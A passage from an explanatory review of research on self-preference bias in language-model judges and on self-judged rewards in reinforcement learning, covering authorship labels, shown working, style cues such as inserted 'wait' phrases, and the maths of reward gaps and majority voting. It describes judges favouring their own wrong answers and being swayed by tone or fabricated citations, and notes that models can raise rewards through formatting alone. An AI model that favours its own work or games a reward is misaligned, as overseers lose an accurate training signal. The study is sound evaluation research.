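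Only the two largest Qwen models have a surplus that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is much stronger for the 72B model (p = 0.0004) than for the 32B (p = 0.019). Even if none of the 11 judges were biased, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. But both models had a positive surplus against every opponent for which there are results. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 20 and 24 problems.

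The results for single opponents also show an error other than self-preference. When Mistral 7B had the right answer, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6% of the vote, but it also gave other models' wrong answers about 95%, so the surplus for its own was only 4.9 points. It rejected Mistral 7B's right answers almost regardless of which model had written the wrong one. Perhaps Mistral 7B's solutions read badly even when they reach the right number.

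Roytburg and colleagues reran three other self-preference studies in the same way. Across all four studies and 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average.

### How good is the control?

The method assumes that the replacement mistake is as hard to spot as the original. This is doubtful for the strongest judges, because few of the available models are as good as Qwen2.5-72B and a weaker model's mistakes are probably easier to spot. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by taking replacements only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, the surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 11.6 to 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.9, so the remaining surplus may be due to chance.

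A judge might reject the 5 because it worked out 12 itself, and it might accept a 12 from anyone, which would be a shared mistake rather than favouritism. To test for this, the researchers kept only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, so that only the working differed. The surplus was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, about three and five standard errors above zero respectively. Agreement on the final answer therefore doesn't explain everything, and the judge also seems to favour something in its own working.

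Roytburg and colleagues read these checks as support for their main result. The checks do support the claim that most judges show little or no favouritism, but the surplus for the two strongest Qwen models depends quite a lot on which replacements the researchers choose.

Results for newer models are harder to interpret because they lack this control. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 97% of cases correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as a failing program from an unrelated model. GPT-5's failing programs probably contain subtler errors than those of weaker models, which could explain much of this ratio. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling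 for difficulty and judge quality.

### Why one study has 86% and the other 54%

Even before the control is applied, the two studies report different figures for Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong answers, 54.1% and 86.2%. The figures differ mainly because Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities, while Chen and colleagues count verdicts. A judge that gave its own wrong answer a 60% probability every time would choose that answer in 100% of verdicts, but its average probability would be 60%.

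The studies also weight opponents differently. Roytburg and colleagues' figures for the six opponents with data average 65% when weighted equally, which suggests that the overall 54.1% gives more weight to opponents with more cases. Weighting would then explain about 11 of the 32 points between the studies. The control lowers the figure from 54.1% to 20.0%, not from 86% to 20%.

### Does it help to reason before the verdict?

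Chen and colleagues also let five judges reason step by step before giving their verdicts, and harmful self-preference fell for all five. Roytburg and colleagues tried this with the same models and got mixed results. The figures below are for MATH500, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Harmful verdicts (Chen and colleagues) | Vote for its own wrong answer (Roytburg and colleagues) | Surplus after the control |
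|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% → 22.8% | 32.9% → 16.2% | −4.7 → −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% → 21.2% | 21.4% → 29.4% | −3.8 → +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% | 49.7% → 46.6% | +9.4 → +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% | 35.7% → 45.9% | −2.8 → +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% | 49.1% → 46.6% | +12.4 → +8.3 |

The two studies disagree about the preference even before the control. For Qwen2.5-7B, harmful verdicts fell by two thirds with reasoning in one study, while the vote for its own wrong answers barely moved in the other. Some disagreement about the last column alone would be easier to explain, because reasoning could help a judge find mistakes in anyone's work, and so reduce harmful verdicts, without making it more impartial between its own mistakes and another model's.

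Ties may explain part of this. A tie doesn't count as a harmful verdict, so a judge that calls more ties after reasoning scores better on Chen and colleagues' measure even if it never picks the right answer. The before and after figures in Roytburg and colleagues' study also describe different sets of problems. Qwen2.5-7B had 29 cases without reasoning and 148 with it.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that reasoning helps, but their results look better outside mathematics. With reasoning, the surplus fell for all five judges on factual knowledge and for four of the five on programming. The evidence against reasoning comes mainly from two Qwen models on MATH500.

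Chen and colleagues also tested long-reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Their harmful rates were lower still, between 15% and 35%, but these models were judging their own answers, so both the judge and the mistakes had changed. *Beyond the Surface*, however, found that one such model overrated its own open-ended answers by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference when models checked whether an answer had followed simple instructions.

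The amount of reasoning may matter. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 100 tokens before its verdict, too few to rework most competition problems, while the long-reasoning models wrote around 800 to 1,500. Reasoning that is long enough to redo the work probably reduces a judge's errors in mathematics, but it is unclear whether it reduces favouritism. A cleaner experiment would use the same pairs with and without reasoning and report ties separately.

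### What could cause the remaining preference?

One proposed cause is self-recognition, meaning that a model might prefer a text because it recognises it as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of two other models and of humans with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better these models became at it, the more strongly they preferred their own work. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

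Roytburg and colleagues cast doubt on this evidence when they applied their control to the same kind of summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than for those of other models. Here too the result depends on the replacements, and it also depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time. Self-recognition would at least explain this difference, since Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognised their own summaries less well without a second one for comparison. In that setting, only GPT-4 could still recognise its own summaries to any useful degree, and even GPT-4 rarely said that a text was its own. Self-judged rewards usually come from judging single answers, so tests that compare two answers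 may overstate the favouritism a developer would see in training.

The other main explanation is that models prefer familiar text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token, as it tends to do for its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices between chat replies with human choices. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity replies more than humans did. At a given perplexity, most also treated their own replies much like anyone else's, which suggests that the preference comes from familiarity rather than authorship. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-4's ratings of summaries.

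Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in different languages, and its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in those preferences.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue against familiarity more directly. Ten recent models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. The models had recognisable tastes. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Familiarity should therefore have led the models to rate their own selections higher. But self-preference vanished from the average rating once the researchers allowed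 for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on just two neighbouring scores. The experiment is a limited test of familiarity, because the models chose from a ready-made list and did not write any text for the judges to read. (Telling the judges whose selection they were reading did change their ratings, an effect that the next section covers.)

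All this evidence comes from summaries, chat replies and story ideas, so we can only guess how much of it applies to Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points on MATH500. The greedy answers there make an effect of familiarity more likely, because a greedy answer is close to the most familiar solution the judge could read. Training uses sampled answers, which are usually less familiar and vary more.

### What the cause means for a reward

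A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a reward whether the judge favoured it or just couldn't find the mistake. Of Qwen2.5-72B's vote, 34 points would have gone to any model's wrong answer and 20 went only to its own, but point for point they do the same damage.

The cause determines which remedies can work. If the judge recognises its own work, a developer could disguise the answers or use a judge from another family. If the judge favours familiar text, another model trained on similar text may have the same bias, so it might be better to rewrite all the answers in one style, which reduced self-preference in *Beyond the Surface*. None of these remedies helps a judge follow a calculation that it doesn't understand. That inability seems to be the larger problem for most of the judges on MATH500, and it calls for a more capable judge or a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

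Self-recognition and familiarity would also act differently within a training group. The model wrote every answer in the group, so a bonus for authorship could raise all the scores and their average by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged. A bonus for familiarity would vary between answers and favour the model's most typical solutions. If the model usually gets 12 for Danny's problem, those are the solutions that end in 12.

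## How authorship and answer format change the verdict

When a judge compares its own answer with another model's, the two texts differ in wording and working as well as in authorship. Researchers can isolate the effect of authorship by giving a judge the same text twice and changing only who appears to have written it. They can study format by keeping the answer fixed and varying whether the judge sees the working, how the text is styled or how the prompt asks for the verdict.

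### The same answer from two apparent authors

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, and hidden markers tell it which turns came from the user and which it wrote itself. Anyone who controls the markers can make a text look like the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with six open models. They put an answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked how confident the model was that it was correct. For multiple-choice questions, the two prompts that ask for a percentage differ like this:

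| | Answer shown as the model's own | Answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "Answer the following multiple-choice question" | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" |
| Position of the answer | In the model's turn | In the user's turn, after the question |
| Request | "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" | "how confident are you that the answer is correct?" |

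For GSM8K, the researchers removed the options and showed a single answer. The table below gives the increase when they presented that answer as the model's own. All figures are in percentage points, so a rise in calibration error from 0.10 to 0.20 counts as 10.

| Model | Confidence, P(True) | Calibration error, P(True) | Confidence, percentage | Confidence, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.0 | +15.0 | +30.2 | +28.9 |
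| Llama 3.1 70B | +36.6 | +24.8 | +17.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | +36.3 | +29.4 | +10.0 | +23.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | +8.5 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.2 | +14.3 | +1.2 | +20.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.2 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Average | +19.5 | +14.2 | +10.1 | +13.5 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With P(True), Llama 3.1 70B was 36.6 points more confident in "its own" answers, while Gemma 3 27B barely changed. Qwen3 30B became somewhat more confident, but its calibration barely worsened. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the larger Llama model showed a larger effect than the smaller one with P(True) but a smaller effect with percentages and words.

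The calibration figures also suggest that the models were judging bare numbers given without working, which is how the prompts present the answer. Overconfidence can't raise the calibration error above the share of wrong answers, so a rise of 29.4 points for Qwen3 4B means that at least 29% of the answers it judged were wrong. Yet Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B solves 92.5% of GSM8K. The lack of working is the most likely explanation for this difference, so the 19.5 points may not carry over to full solutions, which are what a developer would normally reward.

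The two prompts also differ in more than authorship. One says "your answer" and the other "the answer", and their opening words differ. A user who shows a model an answer and asks about it may also seem to doubt it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, should instead make models more confident in the user's answers. That makes the result more striking, but using identical wording in both prompts would still be a cleaner test.

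In their main experiment, on MMLU, the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own choice, including options it would never have picked. Average confidence was higher than for answers presented as the user's, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with words. Because the model hadn't written these answers, the effect can't come from familiar phrasing or from a mistake it made while solving. The design isolates the effect of the label well, but it only approximates real self-judgement.

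Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model was asked for its confidence, the total was 135% to 243% when the options were presented as the user's answers and 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own. On MMLU, GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 7.6 points with P(True), 11.2 with percentages and 22.2 with words.

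Models were more confident in answers presented as their own than as the user's, whether the answers were right or wrong. The increase was clearest for a group of wrong answers that got almost no confidence when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report calibration but not AUROC, so it's unclear how much worse the models became at telling right answers from wrong ones. An equal increase for every answer in a training group would leave the advantages unchanged, but a larger increase for wrong answers would shrink the gap between right and wrong answers that training depends on.

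As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This needs no retraining. On MMLU it reduced the average calibration error from 0.288 to 0.190 with P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 with percentages, and from 0.501 to 0.240 with words. Even 0.190 is still a large error. The base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, had an error of only 0.096 with P(True).

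Many developers who use self-judged rewards may already have a similar remedy in place. Rentschler and Roberts, for example, put the finished solution into a new prompt, and Lu and colleagues had the judge grade the solution as a student's work. The authorship effect is a bigger concern when the model gives its verdict in the same conversation as its answer.

Labels can matter outside question answering too, as they did for the story ideas in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

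### Correcting the user's mistake but not one's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error more readily in the user's text than in their own. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, followed by "The answer is 3." The model objected and gave the right answer when that sentence was in the user's turn, but stopped without correcting it when the sentence was in the model's own turn, even though it could have continued.

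Tsui ran this test on 14 open models without reasoning training, using 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with an inserted error and 448 solutions containing genuine errors by language models. The main measure, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the same error in the user's turn)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's turn would reach it in only about 28 when the same error is in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

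These numbers overstate how much changing the label could improve self-judgement, because the models hadn't made the errors themselves and many were easy to spot. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This low rate fits the finding by Roytburg and colleagues that most judges pick their own wrong answers because they can't tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it.

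The blind spot may also arise more because models don't start checking than because they trust their own work. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Asking for a verdict should have a similar effect, since it tells the model to check. The 64.5% doesn't estimate how often a model misjudges its own answers, because Tsui measured only whether the model reached the right final answer.

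Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary instruction-following datasets, the typical example contains no words of self-correction such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two of the three datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, so current reasoning models probably have less of it. Tsui attributes the effect to the conversational role and not to authorship, because the test can't separate whose turn contains the error from where the error appears in the conversation.

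Reviewing an answer in a fresh session would also make it look like someone else's to the model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) offers this as one reason separate review sessions might help, but does not measure the blind spot directly.

### Showing the working

Showing a judge the working as well as the final answer lets it check the steps, but can also lead it to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) compared judging with and without the working in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using 500 GSM8K problems and MATH500. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first.

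In several of their comparisons, a model judged its own answers without being told they were its own. The table gives acceptance rates, recalculated as separate shares of the right and wrong answers, first with the answer alone and then with the working. The last column is the AUROC these verdicts imply. The MATH500 row uses a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers.

| Model judging its own answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
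|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 76.2% → 99.8% | 12 → 26 of 30 | 0.68 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 72.1% → 100% | 17 → 26 of 30 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 93.9% → 100% | 19 → 20 of 21 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, GSM8K | 64.6% → 98.7% | 11 → 19 of 22 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 88.6% → 100% | 37 → 59 of 70 | 0.68 → 0.58 |

When the models saw the working as well as the final number, they accepted nearly every answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in judging its own GSM8K answers rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. Its AUROC fell because it rejected only four of its 30 wrong answers, compared with more than half when it saw only the number.

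The GSM8K rows are based on very few wrong answers, so the AUROC changes for the other three models mean little. The MATH500 result is more reliable, and is a bad sign for rewards built on these judgements.

Other judges of the same balanced set reacted differently to seeing the working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, accepting 38 of the 70 wrong answers instead of 49, but also only 55 of the 70 right ones instead of 68. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.7% with the number alone to 90.0% with the working. Of the six judges, only Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate. Qwen3-8B had written all the answers, so these results concern judges in general.

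Wrong working seems most persuasive when a strong model writes it. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22 of the 500 GSM8K problems wrong. GPT-4o accepted 5 of those wrong answers without the working and 16 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 3 without it and 6 with it. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, seeing DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers from 17% to 87%. A model that judges its own solutions always reads working written by a model as strong as itself.

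To test what made the reasoning convincing, Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on factual questions. The same model then accepted 61.0% of the answers, compared with 91.0% when the reasoning was intact and 63.0% when there was none. Because the statements didn't change the argument, much of the persuasive effect seems to come from smooth, coherent prose. Making the statements false reduced acceptance further, to 47.6%. The same insertions had much less effect at the end of the reasoning. Tu and colleagues ran this test only on factual questions, where a judge has no calculation to follow.

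Tu and colleagues also provide a rough check on the authorship effect, using factual questions. They had three Qwen3 models write an answer and judge it in the same reply, which made it evident that the answer was the model's own. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers this way, and 61.7% as a separate judge that could see the reasoning. The difference was also small for Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-32B accepted slightly fewer answers when it judged them in the same reply. Making authorship evident therefore made little difference here, in contrast to the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. One possible reason is that the visible reasoning had already swayed the verdict. Another is that an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show shifts in confidence that don't cross the threshold.

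### Style, and phrases that imitate reflection

In most tests of style, a judge chooses between two answers, usually written by other models, so these tests concern judges in general. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models decide whether both, one or neither of two solutions to a mathematics problem was right. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these decisions from the solutions' vocabulary or from sequences of parts of speech, such as noun–verb–noun. The classifiers predicted roughly 70% to 75% of four large judges' decisions.

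The 70% figure is too weak to support Stephan and colleagues' conclusion that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning. Vocabulary also reflects how hard a problem is and perhaps which model wrote the solution, and both help predict whether the solution is right. So even the verdicts of a judge that followed every step perfectly would be fairly predictable from vocabulary. Always guessing the most common verdict would also predict some decisions correctly, which makes 70% less impressive.

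When one solution was right and the other wrong, the judges did well if the stronger model had written the right one, but their accuracy was often below 20% if the weaker model had. Qwen2.5-72B's tendency to reject Mistral 7B's right answers on MATH500 looks like the same problem.

Later studies change the style directly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs of replies that humans had ranked. For most features of style, they had a model rewrite the pair so that the worse reply gained the feature and the better one lost it. To test a phrase that imitates reflection, they put the better reply first and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the worse one, as if it were correcting the first. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that each change made wrong.

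| Judge | Length | Confident tone | Formatting | "Wait" phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 23.3% | 42.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.7% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 11.9% |

Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because judges don't always give the same verdict twice. Zhou and colleagues don't subtract the rate at which verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated, which matters most for the smaller figures. The replies also came from general chat data, where "better" is partly a matter of taste. On a mathematics problem, a judge that can do the calculation has a firmer basis for ignoring style.

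Wang, Lou and colleagues first described the effect of the "wait" phrase in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), having found it in DeepSeek models judging chat replies. They suggest that reasoning models learn to treat later text as the conclusion of earlier text because their training examples end with the answer. Such phrases also appear within single solutions, but Lu and colleagues found them in nearly all of Qwen3's solutions, so they may distort comparisons within a training group very little. Judges can also be swayed by deliberate tricks, such as invented citations or claims that most people favour an answer.

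The most recent of these tests includes mathematics. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared ordinary language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed reply in a single pass and write no text. To test the effect of tone, they used pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, drawn from GSM8K, MATH and a science test. When they rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. This shows how much tone can affect a verdict given without any reasoning, which is also how P(True) works. It doesn't show that an angry tone can make a right answer look wrong, because both answers in each pair were correct.

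The 2026 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased overall than the typed decision models. Unlike many earlier judges, they rarely changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

### How the prompt asks for the verdict

A model that judges an answer consistently should give opposite replies to "Is it correct?" and "Is it wrong?" Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, put both questions to models about their own GSM8K answers, then asked again for a final answer. They scored that final answer, so the results show how the question affected it and only indirectly how the question affected the model's verdict.

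GPT-4o-mini solved 92.0% of the problems on its first attempt. When it had to reply with one word before answering again, it scored about the same after "correct?" (90.9%) and "wrong?" (91.4%). When it also had to explain its one-word reply, it scored 83.1% after "correct?" and 78.5% after "wrong?". Llama 3.2 3B started at 62.8% and also did worse after "wrong?", by 5.2 points with one word and 3.1 with an explanation.

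The question seems to affect how readily a model abandons its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Across models and prompts, Liu and colleagues found that when a model changed more of its wrong answers, it also tended to change more of its right ones. A question that implies doubt may therefore lead a model to catch more errors and reject more right answers without getting better at telling them apart. The models gave their explanations after answering yes or no, so the explanations couldn't have informed the verdicts. These models are old, and current ones may be steadier.

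The reply scale affects calibration more. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented MMLU answers as the model's own, the average calibration error was more than twice as high with percentages as with P(True), and the error for ratings in words was in between. The models tended to give high percentages to nearly every answer option, although three in four were wrong.

The authorship effect was not consistently small on any scale. The increase in confidence was largest with words on MMLU and with P(True) on GSM8K. On GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B's confidence rose by only 1.2 points with percentages but by 20.4 with words. A small increase isn't necessarily evidence that a model judges fairly, because its confidence may already have been near 100%. For a reward, it is more important that the scale separates right answers from wrong ones to the same problem, which calibration error doesn't measure.

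Multiple choice could exaggerate the authorship effect, because the options make it easy to assign a model an answer it would never give. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore repeated the MMLU test without options. The increase in confidence fell from 15.8 to 7.5 points with P(True), from 18.1 to 16.5 with percentages and from 26.8 to 19.6 with words. On GSM8K, where the answers are free-form numbers, the increase with P(True) was larger than in either version of MMLU, so the answer format can't be the main cause. This comparison is loose because the subject also changed, and testing the same mathematics problems in both formats would be better.

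A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict should be less swayed by how an answer is presented, because it can redo the calculation. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the lower sensitivity of DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reversed 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts across all the tests, compared with 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Kimi K2 Instruct, a large model without reasoning training, reversed only 12.4%, so general ability may explain much of the difference. Tu and colleagues allowed no reasoning before the verdict, and their judges might have accepted fewer wrong solutions if they had reasoned first.

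### When the scoring misses a right answer

Some apparent effects of format come from the automatic scorer rather than the judge. The scorer usually looks for the final answer in a particular place, such as a box or the last line. If a model solves Danny's problem but writes "three dollars" without a box, the scorer may find no answer and mark the solution wrong, which is called an extraction failure. If a judge then correctly accepts the solution, the results count this as accepting a wrong answer.

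Extraction failures inflate the measured false positive rate, as mistakes in the answer key do, but they can also depend on the prompt. If one prompt leads a model to omit the answer box more often than another does, researchers may mistake a change in formatting for a change in reasoning or judgement.

Something like this probably happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 93.1% of GSM8K with step-by-step working. Its score fell to 63.6% when it also had to say in one word whether its answer was correct, to 26.6% when it had to say whether it was wrong, and to 2.5% when it had to give probabilities for the two. Gemini probably often gave the word or the probabilities and left out the final answer, or put it where the scorer couldn't find it. This is more likely than a request for probabilities making it abandon nearly every right answer, especially since it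 scored 92.5% when the prompt asked it to evaluate its answer critically and revise it if needed.

A judge's reply may also contain no clear yes or no. If researchers count such replies as rejections, the judge appears stricter than it is, on both right and wrong answers. Lukassen and colleagues leave these replies out, which is safe as long as they are rare and don't cluster on hard problems.

Many researchers now use another model to compare the final answer with the key, since it can recognise that "three dollars" and "$3.00" are the same. Tu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B for this, and Tsui used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Tsui checked Gemini's decisions on 238 samples against those of two other models, all three agreed 95.0% of the time. That agreement is high enough to measure a large effect, but perhaps not to study the few mistakes of a strong solver. In training, a model can also raise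 its score just by learning to put the answer in the box, as the expected format requires.

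## How errors of judgement become errors of reward

GRPO compares answers within a group of attempts at the same problem, so whether a judge's reward is useful depends on how often it accepts right answers as well as wrong ones. The reward can be useful even if the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers, or harmful even if it accepts only 20%. A short calculation relates a judge's error rates to the direction in which training pushes the model.

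### The reward gap

Suppose a model samples eight answers to Danny's problem. Five of them are 12, which is also the model's greedy answer, and three are 3, the right answer. A judge gives each answer a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let *t* be its true positive rate on this problem and *f* its false positive rate. A right answer earns 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is *t*. In the same way, a wrong answer's expected reward is *f*. The difference between them is

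reward gap = *t* − *f*

The gap is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that ignores the answers, and negative for a judge that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share *c* of the answers is right, the average is *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*, and the subtraction leaves

advantage of a right answer = (1 − *c*)(*t* − *f*)

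advantage of a wrong answer = −*c*(*t* − *f*)

The sign of the gap therefore determines which answers become more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that subtracting the group average cancels the part of the reward that right and wrong answers share. The judge in the 100-problem table accepted 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.35. If those rates held on every problem, the expected advantages would be the same as from a judge that accepted 35% of right answers and no wrong ones.

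Now suppose the judge accepts a 12 from Danny with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.4. With five 12s and three 3s, the average reward is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.7125. The table compares this judge with three other rewards for the same eight answers. The frequency reward for an answer is the fraction of the eight samples that match it.

| Reward | For a 12 (wrong) | For a 3 (right) | Group average | Advantage of a 12 | Advantage of a 3 |
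|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 |
| Judge's verdict | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7125 | +0.1875 | −0.3125 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Frequency | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.531 | +0.094 | −0.156 |

Only the answer-key reward makes the 3s more likely. The majority-vote reward pushes their probability down just as strongly, and the frequency reward appears to be the mildest of the harmful rewards.

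GRPO in its original form can remove that mildness, because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) notes that the result doesn't change if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Under both the majority vote and the frequency reward, every 12 earns one fixed amount and every 3 earns a smaller one, so after the division both rewards give the same advantages, +0.77 for a 12 and −1.29 for a 3. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts differ even among identical answers, which raises the standard deviation, so its advantages are smaller, roughly +0.41 and −0.69.

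### Accurate across problems, useless within them

These formulas use rates for a single problem, but most published rates pool many problems. Suppose a model samples eight answers to each of 100 problems, half of them easy and half hard. It gets seven answers right on each easy problem and one right on each hard problem. The judge can tell only whether a problem is easy or hard, so it accepts every answer to the easy problems and rejects every answer to the hard ones.

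This judge accepts 350 of the 400 right answers and 50 of the 400 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 87.5% and its pooled gap is 0.75. Both figures are high, but all eight answers to any one problem get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

A test on greedy answers makes the judge look even better. The greedy answer is probably right on the easy problems and wrong on the hard ones. If that holds for all 100 problems, the judge scores 100%. Adding more problems wouldn't expose the fault, because the test would still include only one answer to each problem, either right or wrong.

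On Danny's problem, too, a greedy test would show only that the judge accepts the 12 with a probability of 90%. The result would be the same whether the judge accepted the 3s 40% of the time, a gap of −0.5, or 100% of the time, a gap of +0.1. Training would favour the 12s in the first case and the 3s in the second.

Telling these cases apart requires a test with both right and wrong answers to the same problem. In a small test of this kind by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had an average reward gap of about 0.01 when judging its own solutions, and GPT-4 had a gap of about 0.58 when judging those same solutions.

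The gap is also undefined when every answer in a group is wrong. An answer key would give all of them zero, and training would skip the problem, but a judge that gives scores may rate some wrong answers above others, which keeps the problem in training. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever its score is above the group's average, which happens often on hard problems. If a judge gives seven wrong answers 2 out of 10 and an eighth wrong answer 4, the average is 2.25 and the eighth answer has an advantage of +1.75.

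### Why majority voting ends in a single answer

Majority voting is a simple case of a model rewarding itself, because it needs no judge. *TRUER* (2026) describes a group of 32 answers in which 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are right and four are wrong in other ways. Each of the 18 gets an advantage of +0.4375, while the 10 right answers get −0.5625 each, the same as the other four wrong ones. The next group will probably contain even more copies of the shared wrong answer.

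Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state where this leads. If training rewards the majority answer and nothing else, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The result follows from an equation they derive for how each answer's probability changes:

1. Give every possible answer to a problem its own adjustable score, and let the scores determine the probabilities. Training changes the scores in tiny steps that increase the expected reward.
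2. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely answer. With enough samples, that answer wins the vote, so it earns 1 and all others earn 0. The expected reward is then *p*.
3. The score of the leading answer rises at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). The score of any other answer, with probability *q*, falls at a rate of *qp*. The leader therefore stays in the lead.
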